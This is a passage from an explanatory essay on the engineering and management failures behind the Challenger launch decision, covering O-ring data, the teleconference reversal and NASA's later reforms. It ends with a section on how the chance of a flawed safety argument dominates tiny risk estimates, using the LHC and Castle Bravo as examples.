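This bounding argument assumed that the ring had already sealed when the jet struck it. If it has not, gas streams past it and strips away rubber much faster. Engineers called this *blow-by*, and they saw it in a field joint after flight 51-C, which launched on 24 January 1985 with its rings at 53°F (12°C). Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer, found the grease between the rings black along more than 100 degrees of the joint's circumference. Heat had also reached a secondary ring for the first time.

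Thiokol told Marshall on 8 February 1985 that low temperature had made blow-by more likely, and noted that Florida had just had its worst temperature change on record. It concluded that the condition was undesirable but acceptable. A later version of its analysis ran to 18 pages, but by the headquarters review on 21 February it had been reduced to one chart, which did not mention temperature.

On flight 51-B, in April 1985, the primary ring in the joint between one booster and its nozzle never sealed. It lost 4.3 millimetres of rubber, more than twice the 1.8 millimetre maximum in Thiokol's latest model, and gas then eroded the secondary ring as well. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle joint, the one for the field joints was suspect too. He replied that a low-pressure leak check had missed a ring that could never have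 sealed, and that a stronger check would now catch one. But the stronger check could not show whether a good ring would seal in the cold.

The higher pressure, which field joints already received, also blew holes in the putty. Thiokol and NASA both knew this, and the holes were the suspected cause of erosion. According to the Commission's table, field-joint rings were damaged on one of the first nine flights, before the pressure was permanently raised, and on six of the next fifteen.

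In July 1985 Mulloy put a *launch constraint* on the shuttle because of the nozzle damage. A constraint meant that NASA should not launch until it had resolved the problem or had grounds to believe it would not recur. Mulloy waived it for every later flight, explaining that he took it to require a fresh look at the data each time. In December Thiokol asked to close the problem. Thiokol's Brian Russell, who drafted the request, told the Commission that he did so "because I was asked to do it". On 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch, staff at Marshall entered the problem as closed. Mulloy said this was a mistake. Because of it, the constraint did not come up in the review for Challenger's flight.

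### What Thiokol's engineers had, and what they lacked

Thiokol had run one experiment on the effect of cold, in early 1985. Engineers squeezed a ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart at roughly the speed of an opening joint. At 100°F (38°C) the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F (10°C) it had not regained contact when they stopped the test after ten minutes.

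The trend was clear, but the experiment left out the gas pressure that seats the ring in a real joint. A ring that loses contact for 2.4 seconds could not by itself seal a joint that opens in 0.6 seconds, yet most warm joints had sealed without trouble. The pressure must therefore have helped a great deal to seal them, and nobody had measured whether it could do the same for a cold ring.

The engineers also wrote a series of memos as their worry grew. On 31 July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, that if a field joint failed as the nozzle joint had, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and people could die. He asked for a dedicated team. Three weeks later Arnold Thompson, who supervised structural design, proposed thicker shims and a slightly thicker ring as quick fixes. According to the text of his memo published by the Online Ethics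 Center, he expected the extra rubber to help the ring respond. Thompson later said some colleagues had feared that inspectors would confuse two nearly identical sizes. In October Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol manager, opened a report with "HELP!" and complained of constant delays to the team's work.

These memos dealt mainly with how fast the joint opened and how little support the team received. Thiokol did not mention temperature when it briefed Marshall on the seals on 10 September. At an August briefing for NASA headquarters, Thiokol and Marshall had called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joints the most critical weakness, but concluded that it was safe to keep flying.

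Nobody had tested the seals at anything close to the forecast temperature, which was in the twenties Fahrenheit. The coldest bench test was at 50°F and the coldest flight was at 53°F. Thiokol had fired full-size motors on the ground at 40, 45 and 49°F (4 to 9°C) between 1978 and 1980 without damage to the seals, which was evidence against a temperature effect. But the Commission judged the test programme inadequate, partly because those motors were fired lying on their sides. The motors' specified minimum of 40°F applied to the propellant, which cools slowly because of its large mass. On launch day the propellant averaged about 57°F (14°C), while parts of the joints were near 28°F (−2°C).

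After the accident, engineers ran the missing tests on small-scale rigs. With the narrow gap that probably existed in the failed joint, the rings did not seal at 25°F (−4°C), and they sealed consistently without blow-by only at 55°F (13°C). With a wider gap, they usually sealed even at 25°F. Sealing depended on how tightly each joint fit as well as on temperature, which may be why only one of Challenger's six field joints is known to have burned through.

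### The two plots

On the evening before the launch, Thiokol first advised waiting. Engineers and managers looked at how past O-ring damage related to temperature, but the managers compared only the flights with damaged field-joint O-rings.

| Joint temperature | Flight | Damage to field-joint rings |
|---|---|---|
| 53°F (12°C) | 51-C, January 1985 | Three rings, in two joints |
| 57°F (14°C) | 41-B, February 1984 | One ring eroded |
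| 58°F (14°C) | 61-C, January 1986 | One ring eroded |
| 63°F (17°C) | 41-C, April 1984 | Heat marks on one ring |
| 70°F (21°C) | STS-2, November 1981 | One ring eroded |
| 70°F (21°C) | 41-D, August 1984 | One ring eroded |
| 75°F (24°C) | 61-A, October 1985 | Blow-by at two rings |

The Commission plotted the number of incidents on each of these flights against temperature. The worst flight is at the cold end, the next worst is at the warm end, and the others lie in a row between them. Cherry, in *Challenger*, reprints the introduction to a 1989 paper by the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, who describe the points as a U. They write that the group concluded from the U that the flight history gave no evidence of a temperature effect. Cherry wonders whether people would have drawn the right conclusion if the flight at 75°F had damaged one ring instead of two.

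The Commission's second plot adds the sixteen flights whose field joints came back undamaged, all of which launched with joints at 66°F (19°C) or warmer. So all four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the nineteen warmer ones. (The Commission's figure of three in twenty includes the flight whose boosters sank.) If the seven damaged flights were scattered at random among the twenty-three, regardless of temperature, the chance that they would include the four coldest is about 1 in 250.

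The managers had left out the undamaged flights because they thought these held no information about temperature. This is like looking for a link between rain and car crashes by studying only the crashes, without counting the trips in the rain that ended safely.

### How likely was a failure?

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an event change with some other quantity. A worked example in the Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, an appendix to a 1988 National Research Council report, uses the same technique on the same twenty-three flights. For joints leak-checked at the higher pressure, it gives

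ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 8.3 − 0.17 *t*

where *p* is the chance that gas erodes the primary ring in any one field joint and *t* is the joint's temperature in Fahrenheit. At 53°F the chance is about one in three for each joint, or two joints out of six, which is what flight 51-C had. At 31°F (−1°C), the temperature that both analyses used for Challenger, it is 95 per cent.

Erosion alone would not destroy a shuttle, so the committee multiplied the chance of erosion by the chance of each further step towards failure. Of the 24 eroded primary rings in field and nozzle joints, 7 had also let gas past, and in 2 of those 7 cases the gas had eroded the secondary ring. No secondary ring had ever failed completely, so engineers would have to judge how likely an eroded one was to fail. If that chance is one in four, the chance of losing at least one of the six joints is about 11 per cent, and if it is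 one in two, about 21 per cent. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley put the chance of catastrophic failure at 31°F at 13 per cent or more. Waiting for 60°F (16°C) would have reduced it to about 2 per cent.

These figures are much less certain than they look. At 31°F, the launch was 22 degrees colder than any previous flight, and the committee's 90 per cent interval for the chance of erosion at that temperature runs from 50 to 100 per cent. The calculation also assumes that erosion comes before blow-by, whereas the Commission thought that Challenger's ring had probably not seated in time. The analysts also had the advantage of working after the accident, when they knew which variable to examine. Before it, leak-check pressure was another plausible explanation, although the committee found that it had no significant effect after allowing for temperature. Still, even a 2 per cent risk would mean losing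 a shuttle about once in fifty launches, which NASA would have found hard to accept at any temperature.

### Did the engineers draw the wrong chart?

In *Visual Explanations*, Edward Tufte, a statistician known for his books on charts, blamed the engineers' presentation. According to *Representation and Misrepresentation* (Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues, 1996), he faulted Thiokol's engineers for not showing the risk in a more convincing graphic. Tufte's own chart plots O-ring damage against temperature and extends the temperature scale to the forecast. AskTog's *From Tog on Software Design*, which uses his charts, claims that this one slide would have saved the crew.

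Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but the reply has merit. He and his co-authors argue that the engineers had asked for the data they needed to explain the blow-by of January 1985 and had not received it. The engineers had also warned managers that continuing to fly without an explanation could be catastrophic. With so little data, they opposed the launch because the forecast was far colder than anything the seals had experienced.

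A plot of all the flights would have been simple to draw, and the statistician Simonoff (1999) thinks it would have raised alarms. But it required a joint temperature for every flight, and it is unclear whether anyone had collected these in one place. The choice of temperature also mattered. In its chapter on the cause of the accident, the Commission sorted flights by air temperature rather than joint temperature, and counted damage on four of the twenty-one warmer launches. The best later estimate gives the crew a better than 80 per cent chance of surviving, so no chart could have shown that a launch would kill everyone aboard, as AskTog claims one could. Tufte also assumes in his criticism that the engineers had to prove the danger.

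### One in a hundred or one in 100,000?

Feynman, who served on the Commission, found that engineers and managers also disagreed about the safety of the shuttle as a whole. The record of other rockets supports the engineers. The committee that worked through the O-ring example took the long-run rate of catastrophic failure for a mature solid rocket motor to be 1 in 50, or 1 in 25 for a pair. For the managers to be right, the shuttle's two boosters would have had to be at least 4,000 times safer than a pair of such motors.

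The shuttle flew 135 missions before it retired in 2011, and two ended in the loss of the vehicle and crew, a rate of about 1 in 68. If the true risk had been 1 in 100,000 on each flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. The two accidents rule out the managers' figure, though they are too few to show that 1 in 100 was exactly right.

### How a known defect became normal

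Feynman compared the decisions to keep flying to Russian roulette. Each time a shuttle came back with eroded rings, he said, people decided that the risk was lower than they had thought and relaxed their standards a little. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, after years in the archives, reached a different view in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an account of her work by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, explains that she set out to study corporate misconduct. She examined the three most controversial apparent breaches of the rules and found that none of them broke the rules. For example, the Commission's members had thought that "waiving" a requirement meant ignoring it, but at NASA a waiver was a formal procedure.

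Vaughan called the process *normalization of deviance*. A group finds a departure from the design, analyses it and decides it can be tolerated. The next time, the group compares the damage with what it has already tolerated instead of with the design. Vaughan thought this continued partly because everyone routinely compromised between safety, cost and schedule, and because details dropped out of reports as they moved up the hierarchy, as the warning about temperature did in February 1985. In her view, the analyses and the safe landings had convinced engineers as well as managers that the risk was acceptable, so nobody was gambling.

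Boisjoly's July memo supports her on this last point. He described the earlier policy of flying "without fear of failure" as "mistakenly accepted", which suggests he did not think only managers had accepted it. But her account fits some people better than others. Ray had objected since 1977. By late 1985 Ebeling thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors, though he admitted he had not told "the right people". Allan McDonald, who directed Thiokol's booster project, later accused some people at both organisations of being untruthful. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the centre, records the Commission's conclusion that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and failed to tell senior officials. The Commission also found that Marshall had broken a NASA rule by not reporting the 1985 launch constraint to the next level of management, which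 is hard to reconcile with Vaughan's picture of people who followed the rules.

The forecast for 28 January is another difficulty for her theory. Mulloy accepted damage if it stayed within what he called "our experience base". A group that really relied on that test should have been alarmed by the forecast, because no shuttle had launched with its seals anywhere near that cold.

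## How was the advice against launching Challenger reversed in one evening?

Early in the evening of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch Challenger in the cold forecast for the next morning. By eleven o'clock, the company's managers had recommended launching. NASA did not record its telephone conferences, so historians depend mainly on what the participants told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident over the following months. The participants disagreed on several points. Times are in Florida time, two hours ahead of Thiokol's plant in Utah.

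### The afternoon

NASA started the discussion about the cold. After crosswinds ended that day's launch attempt, managers asked everyone involved whether anything would prevent a launch at 9.38 the next morning, and nobody mentioned the boosters. But at about one o'clock, Lawrence Wear, who managed the rocket motors for Marshall, asked a Thiokol colleague whether the company was worried about the cold and what it had said about cold after flight 51-C a year earlier.

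At two o'clock the mission management team, the senior group that took responsibility for a flight two days before launch, discussed a forecast that temperatures would be in the low twenties Fahrenheit (around −6°C) for about eleven hours. They talked about water drains, safety showers and the fire-suppression system, but not O-rings. They decided to continue the countdown and asked anyone who found a problem to call.

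By then Wear's question had reached Utah, where Robert Ebeling called the seal engineers together at about 2.30. He remembered them insisting that the forecast was far below anything they had data for. Ebeling telephoned Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior man at the launch site, who obtained a forecast of 22°F (−6°C) at dawn and 26°F at launch. McDonald told Ebeling to involve Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, and said that engineers, not programme managers, should make this decision.

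In a first conference call at 5.45, Thiokol said that NASA should wait until at least noon. Judson Lovingood, deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle projects office, heard this as advice to delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, heard only questions that needed looking into. Lovingood suggested inviting William Lucas, Marshall's director, to a second call and warning Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme from Houston. He also told Reinartz that they should not launch if Thiokol persisted. Reinartz and Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager, visited Lucas at his motel at about seven to tell him of the concern. They did not call Aldrich, which Reinartz later confirmed was his own decision.

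### The teleconference

The main call began at 8.45 with thirty-four people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Roger Boisjoly said he was worried that the primary ring would seat too late. If it did, the backup ring might not seal either. He compared seating a cold, hard ring to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

People on the call asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, and he said he could not. He knew only that the conditions were "away from goodness". Someone pointed out that gas had also got past the seals on a flight at 75°F (24°C). He answered that the soot from the 53°F flight had covered a longer arc and was much blacker.

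Lund then gave Thiokol's recommendation not to launch until the O-rings reached 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at any earlier launch. Mulloy turned to Joseph Kilminster, the Thiokol vice president who normally gave him the company's formal recommendations. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against the engineers' advice.

Thiokol's recommendation should have been enough to stop the launch, because NASA was not willing to overrule the contractor. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch if Thiokol objected. He later explained that "appalled" referred to Thiokol's interpretation of some of the data.

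Mulloy also challenged the interpretation. NASA had accepted since 1982 that the joint might have only one working seal, and had kept flying. He argued that if the cold slowed the primary ring, the secondary would still seal, so the joint would be no worse off than before. But the one seal NASA had agreed to rely on was the primary. When Sally Ride questioned him about this, Mulloy replied that he had not based his decision on the 1982 document, though earlier in the same session he had said that he restated its reasoning during the call (Rogers Commission, *Hearings of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, 1986).

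Hardy's version of the argument was better. He thought any gas that got past the primary ring would do so early, before the joint had opened far, while the secondary ring was still in position to seal. Boisjoly objected that the cold might make everything happen later, and nobody on the call had measured by how much.

Kilminster then asked for five minutes to talk privately. McDonald told the Commission that NASA had directed Thiokol to reassess its data, but Mulloy insisted that the break was Thiokol's idea. Before the private discussion began, McDonald asked Kilminster to consider Hardy's point about the secondary ring. Hardy took this as support for launching, but McDonald spent the next half hour in Florida arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz for a delay.

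### Half an hour off the line

Jerald Mason, the senior vice president who ran the Utah plant, opened the private discussion by saying that they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, the structures engineer, sketched the joint for the managers once more, but stopped when he saw that he was not getting through. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease, then also gave up. Boisjoly recalled that only the managers spoke in favour of launching.

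Four executives then made the decision: Mason, Kilminster, Lund and Calvin Wiggins, who ran the company's space division. Lund was reluctant, and Mason asked him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason and Lund remembered a calm discussion of engineering facts that came down to a judgement call. Boisjoly said nobody asked for his view of the final wording.

The executives gave two main reasons for launching. The first was that the primary ring would still seal even if gas eroded it three times as deeply as in the previous worst case. Even Mulloy later claimed a margin of only two and a half, and the engineers worried that a stiff ring would not seal in time, however much rubber it had left. The second reason was that the secondary ring would seal if the primary did not, which Boisjoly had just disputed.

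At about eleven Kilminster came back on the line, said the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly later explained that he had already made his case and that managers were entitled to decide. The lines had been muted during the break, so Mulloy and Hardy did not know that Thiokol's engineers still objected. Hardy testified that he would not have recommended the launch if he had known.

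Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing. By McDonald's account, McDonald refused to sign it, and Kilminster signed it and faxed it from Utah. Mulloy testified that he knew of no request for McDonald to sign, and that such a request would have been unusual because Kilminster signed all such papers. McDonald then gave Mulloy and Reinartz three reasons to cancel: the O-rings, ice on the launch pad, and rough seas that were driving back the booster recovery ships. He told them he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. They replied that the decision was not his concern and that they would pass on his points as advice.

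### Who had to prove what?

Before a normal launch, Thiokol had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready, and NASA's engineers looked for flaws in its argument. Boisjoly said that on this evening Thiokol's engineers instead had "to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. Lund likewise told the Commission that they had tried and failed to prove that the motor would not work, and that he did not notice the change of roles until several days later.

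The reversal probably could have happened without anyone intending it. Hardy thought the questioning was much like that in many earlier reviews, and he may have been right. Marshall's managers were used to attacking whatever argument a contractor made. This habit protected the crew when the contractor argued that it was ready, but put them at risk when it argued for caution.

Almost everyone on the call could agree that the data were inconclusive. Once Thiokol had to show that the launch was unsafe, rather than that it was safe, this uncertainty became a reason to go ahead instead of a reason to wait. Better data would not have been enough for the engineers to meet that demand. Richard Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that he could never have proved that the seals would fail, since five of the six field joints held on the day.

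### The case for Mulloy and Reinartz

Mulloy's main complaint was that the limit was new. NASA's *launch commit criteria*, the written limits that must hold during a countdown, did not cover joint temperature. In his view, Thiokol was inventing a limit on the eve of a launch, after twenty-four flights without one. McDonald and others remembered him asking, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Mulloy said the quotation was out of context, but agreed that he might have used some of those words. He had meant that a limit of 53°F could keep the shuttle on the ground until spring, so they should think hard about whether the evidence required it.

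Mulloy also had some evidence. In two tests at 30°F (−1°C), a full-size ring had sealed under gas pressure that rose as fast as in a real motor. These tests were colder than those in which Thiokol had measured how slowly the rings sprang back. Mulloy took the results to mean that a ring would seat before the joint opened, but when Ride asked whether the tests had used an actual joint, he said they had used a scaled test device. He also cited many pressure tests of booster cases in which technicians had used harder, thinner rings to imitate the cold.

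Thiokol had also been inconsistent. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) notes that the previous flight, 61-C, had several launch attempts at temperatures below 53°F without objection from Thiokol. The company had presented much the same data in August 1985 and concluded that it was safe to fly. Boisjoly told the committee that nobody had expected such cold again before they could fix the joint. The committee thought the engineers' case might have been less persuasive that evening than it seemed afterwards.

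The committee still concluded that the warning should have stopped the launch, and that NASA should have accepted the opinion of Thiokol's recognised expert until somebody had better information. The missing temperature limit was also weak evidence that no limit was needed. Thiokol's contract required tests of how temperature affected the seals, but nobody had carried them out, even though a quality inspector had marked them complete.

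### Who could have stopped the launch?

NASA divided responsibility for a launch into levels. Contractors, at Level IV, certified their equipment to project managers at Level III, who reported to the programme manager at Level II, who reported to headquarters at Level I. Several people could have delayed Challenger, but most of them heard nothing about the dispute.

| Who | Place in the decision | What they knew before launch |
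|---|---|---|
| Joseph Kilminster, Thiokol | Level IV, certified the boosters | Took part, and reversed the company's advice |
| Lawrence Mulloy and Stanley Reinartz, Marshall | Level III, accepted the boosters for NASA | Took part, and did not report the dispute to Level II |
| William Lucas, director of Marshall | Outside the launch chain, though Reinartz worked at his centre | That some at Thiokol had wanted to wait for 53°F, and that the issue was settled |
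| Arnold Aldrich, programme manager | Level II | Nothing |
| Jesse Moore, head of space flight at headquarters | Level I | Nothing |
| Gene Thomas, launch director in Florida | Ran the launch | Nothing |

At about 11.30 that night, minutes after the teleconference, Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich to warn him that the recovery ships would be out of position and that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes. They did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy explained that the seals were a Level III matter that Level III had resolved, and that nobody had broken a launch criterion. He had to raise the sea conditions because they were outside a written criterion, although only an advisory one.

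On the pad the next morning, an inspector's infrared thermometer read about 25°F (−4°C) on the left booster and about 8°F (−13°C) near the bottom of the right one, where the joint would fail. The inspectors did not report the readings because no launch criterion covered the boosters' surface temperature.

The House committee argued that if Thiokol's engineers had asked for a new launch criterion, Aldrich would have had to hear their case. But managers might have waived even a written limit. The existing criteria included a minimum air temperature of 31°F (−1°C), and on the morning of the launch one manager asked to waive it. The air warmed enough to make the waiver unnecessary, but the committee found that two important managers had been prepared to set the limit aside without fully understanding it.

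The Commission and the House committee disagreed about whether Aldrich or Moore would have stopped the launch. Thomas told the Commission that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known of the advice, and the Commission thought a different decision highly likely if the people in charge had known all the facts. The House committee found no evidence for the Commission's view. It thought Aldrich would have followed the booster specialists at Marshall and Thiokol, who by midnight had agreed to launch.

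The answer probably depends on when he heard. After eleven o'clock, he would have heard that Thiokol recommended launching. At seven, when Reinartz chose not to call him, Thiokol was still advising delay, so he would have had a reason to listen to the main call. The engineers would then have had an audience other than the managers challenging them. No safety specialist was on the call either. According to the Presidential Commission, nobody thought to invite one.

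### Ice on the pad

Aldrich did have to deal with a warning about ice that morning. For the first time, NASA had let water run slowly all night to stop the pipes on the launch pad from freezing, and thick ice had formed on the tower beside the shuttle. Rockwell, the company that built the orbiter (the winged vehicle that carried the crew), feared that flying ice might damage the tiles that protected it from the heat of re-entry.

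Rocco Petrone, the president of Rockwell's shuttle division, told his colleagues in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought the launch unsafe. At the nine o'clock meeting his vice president Robert Glaysher said that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich remembered Rockwell saying, more mildly, that it would not give an unqualified "go" because the ice added a small risk that nobody could measure. NASA's engineers had calculated that the falling ice would miss the orbiter, and Aldrich decided to proceed.

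John Peller, Rockwell's vice president for engineering, admitted that he had never said "no-go". He had told NASA that Rockwell could not prove the launch was safe, and he noted that NASA normally asked for such proof. The Commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous, but it also thought NASA had again seemed to want proof that launching was unsafe. The House committee, however, found that Rockwell had properly conveyed its uncertainty. It also found that the leader of NASA's ice team had advised calling off the launch, although his advice apparently never reached Aldrich.

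The ice flew further than NASA had calculated, far enough to hit the shuttle, though it did not cause the accident. If the O-rings had held, a safe flight would have seemed to confirm NASA's incorrect calculation.

### Was NASA under pressure to launch?

NASA had promised an inexpensive, routine service, which required frequent flights. The House committee put the shuttle's fixed costs at about $1.2 billion a year and the extra cost of each flight at about $60 million, so the average flight would cost about $190 million at nine flights a year and about $110 million at twenty-four, the rate NASA aimed to reach by 1990. In 1976 NASA had predicted 49 flights for fiscal year 1984 and 58 for 1985, but it flew four and eight.

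The Presidential Commission found that even nine flights in 1985 had strained the system. Some workers at the launch site put in 72 hours a week or more. Technicians fitted Challenger with 45 parts taken from other orbiters because NASA was short of spares. NASA held the main readiness review for Challenger while the previous shuttle was still in orbit, so managers could not know that it would return with another eroded O-ring. NASA had put off Challenger's launch three times before crosswinds delayed it again, and two missions sending spacecraft to Jupiter had to launch in May or early June or wait a year.

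Thiokol had financial reasons to please NASA. Its contract rewarded low costs, penalized late delivery, and would deduct $10 million if the boosters caused a disaster. At the time of the accident, the company stood to earn a bonus of about $75 million. Mason said the remarks from Marshall had made little difference to him, because managers are used to such remarks. The Commission concluded that Thiokol had changed its advice to accommodate a major customer.

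After the accident, newspapers reported rumours that people outside NASA had demanded a launch, perhaps so that the crew could speak to President Reagan during his State of the Union address on the evening of the launch. Everyone with a key role in the decision denied to the Commission, under oath, that there had been any outside pressure. Staff who would have arranged a broadcast said nobody had planned one, and NASA scheduled such conversations for no earlier than 48 hours after launch. Those involved had an interest in denying pressure, but no witness or document contradicted them.

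The House committee blamed Congress and the White House for part of the longer-term pressure on NASA. Both had adopted a policy that the shuttle should carry most of the Western world's satellites at competitive prices, without appreciating the effect on safety. The committee thought that without this pressure, NASA might have stopped flying months earlier to fix the joint, or called off the launch that night.

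The two inquiries also disagreed about the main failure. The Commission emphasised a decision process that kept warnings from senior officials. The House committee agreed that Marshall should have passed on the engineers' concerns, but thought the deeper fault was years of poor technical judgement. Managers at every level had heard about the O-rings by August 1985, and nobody had proposed grounding the fleet. A better reporting system would not have helped if senior officials had accepted the same faulty analysis.

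### What changed, and did it last?

NASA grounded the shuttle for more than two and a half years. Engineers redesigned the joint, removing the putty and adding a third O-ring and a metal lip to limit how far the joint could open. No booster joint failed on the 110 flights that followed. The House committee wanted contractors to state clearly, just before each launch, whether they were ready.

In July 1986 NASA created a separate safety office, whose head reported directly to the agency's administrator. The House Committee on Science and Technology supported the idea but could not tell what the office would do. The committee wanted the office's head to have authority to stop a flight. It also found that NASA had cut its safety and quality staff by 71 per cent since 1970, to about 500 people.

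Thiokol meanwhile moved McDonald and Boisjoly to work that gave them less contact with NASA. Its chairman told Congress in June 1986 that he had wanted to avoid friction and had not meant to punish them. He conceded that the company should have seen how it would look. By then McDonald was leading the redesign of the joint.

The safety office did not prevent a similar failure. In January 2003 insulating foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch, and on 1 February the shuttle broke up on its way home, killing all seven crew. Engineers had asked for photographs of the wing during the flight, but managers did not obtain them. The official inquiry found that engineers again had to prove that the situation was unsafe. It also found that the headquarters safety office had no direct authority over the shuttle programme, and that safety staff still depended for funding on the programmes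 they were checking. Diane Vaughan, the sociologist who had studied the Challenger decision, wrote most of the inquiry's chapter comparing the two accidents. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, she argued that decisions by politicians and NASA staff had twice combined to cause a disaster, and warned that the agency was still short of money and under pressure to keep to its schedule.

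## How much is a tiny risk estimate worth if the analysis may be wrong?

NASA's mistake about the ice on Challenger's launch pad did no harm, but any safety analysis can contain a similar one. When the stated risk is very small, the chance of such an error can matter more than the risk. Someone told that the chance of disaster is one in a billion should ask whether the analysts are that unlikely to have made a mistake. Ord and colleagues turned this question into a formula and applied it to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC).

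### The formula

Call the disaster X, and call A the statement that the argument for safety is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P means "the probability of" and the vertical bar means "given". The first half is the chance of disaster if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound. The second half is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed. The rule itself is standard, so people can disagree only about the numbers to put into it. Analysts usually publish just P(X | A), because they cannot allow for mistakes they don't know they have made. *Argument failure* is the possibility that an analysis is wrong in a way that makes its stated probability mean little.

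Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, and its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. The overall risk then depends on how dangerous the action would be if the argument were flawed.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk | Share of the risk that comes from a flawed argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 99.9% |
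| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million | half |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 0.1% |

Ord and colleagues use the second row as their example. The overall risk in that row is one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and it would stay there even if the analysts lowered their estimate to one in a trillion. The published figure is a good guide only if the action would be extremely safe even without the argument.

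A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than stated, and for an ordinary estimate the chances of error in each direction might cancel out. But an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion and could rise by far more, so allowing for a flaw nearly always raises it. If the stated risk were 10 per cent, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw would hardly matter.

### Theory, model and calculation

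An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculation. To estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer needs a *theory* of gravity, such as Newton's or Einstein's. The astronomer then builds a *model* by choosing which bodies to include and entering their positions, speeds and masses. The *calculation* is the arithmetic or computer code that turns the model into a probability. The theory does not have to be exactly true, only accurate enough for the job, as Newton's often is.

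The argument is sound only if all three hold. If each has a 99.9 per cent chance of holding, about one such argument in 330 will fail.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was a failure of theory. He calculated 20 to 40 million years from the planet's rate of heat loss, before anyone knew that radioactivity warms it. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a failure of calculation, because a contractor's software used imperial units where NASA's required metric ones. At Los Alamos, Richard Hamming's visitor wanted him to check only the calculation, but Hamming was worried about the cross sections, which are part of the model.

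Bounding arguments can also fail because their models are wrong. Before the LHC started, a risk analysis had set a "maximum credible incident" for a helium leak. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) reports that the helium flow in the September 2008 accident was substantially larger than that maximum.

### Castle Bravo

Ord and colleagues' main example of a failed model is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. They give the predicted yield as 4 to 8 megatons, while Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives 5 to 6. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, about two and a half times the prediction.

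The fuel was a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. About 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6, which produces tritium when a neutron hits it. Tritium is a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily. The designers at Los Alamos understood the theory but left out a reaction, because they treated the rest of the lithium, lithium-7, as inert. In the explosion, fast neutrons broke up the lithium-7 too, which made more tritium and so more fusion.

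The wartime analysis of whether a bomb could ignite the air could have contained the same kind of mistake, but its safety margin at fission-bomb temperatures was far larger than a factor of two and a half.

Planners can prepare for a model to be wrong. In *Castle Bravo*, a history by a Los Alamos scientist and a US defence agency official, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) write that the test's yield was "not a total surprise". Eleven days before the test, the designers had told its leaders that the yield could be that high and that safety plans should allow for it. William Ogle, who commanded the scientists at the site, had earlier set aircraft distances using an even larger yield, which may have saved lives.

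The fallout forecast failed more seriously. At a briefing the night before, the planners considered the winds at about 10,000 feet, which were light and variable. They assumed what they called the most pessimistic case, a 10-knot wind blowing towards the inhabited atolls, and concluded that fallout should not reach the islands. But the fallout on Rongelap came from much higher in the cloud, so the wind they had been pessimistic about turned out not to matter. About 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation, and a Japanese fisherman whose boat was caught in the fallout died. Kunkle and Ristvet think the islands would have been contaminated even at the predicted yield, since a 7-megaton test later in the series produced a cloud of similar height.

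### How often is scientific work wrong?

Nobody knows how often safety analyses are wrong, so Ord and colleagues looked for comparable figures. One study found that journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers, and estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Another found errors in about 11 per cent of statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, mostly from rounding and copying. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, uses these rates to suggest that the chance of an error in the LHC safety assessment was something like 1 in 10 or 1 in 100.

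These rates are hard to apply to the LHC. Physicists may make fewer errors than medical researchers, as Ord and colleagues allow, and a rounding error seldom reverses a conclusion. The formula also works only if "flaw" has the same meaning throughout. If any error counts, flaws are common but the risk of disaster given a flaw is tiny, whereas if only errors that overturn the conclusion count, flaws are much rarer but the risk given a flaw is higher. Combining the frequency of flaws from the first definition with the risk given a flaw from the second greatly overstates the overall risk.

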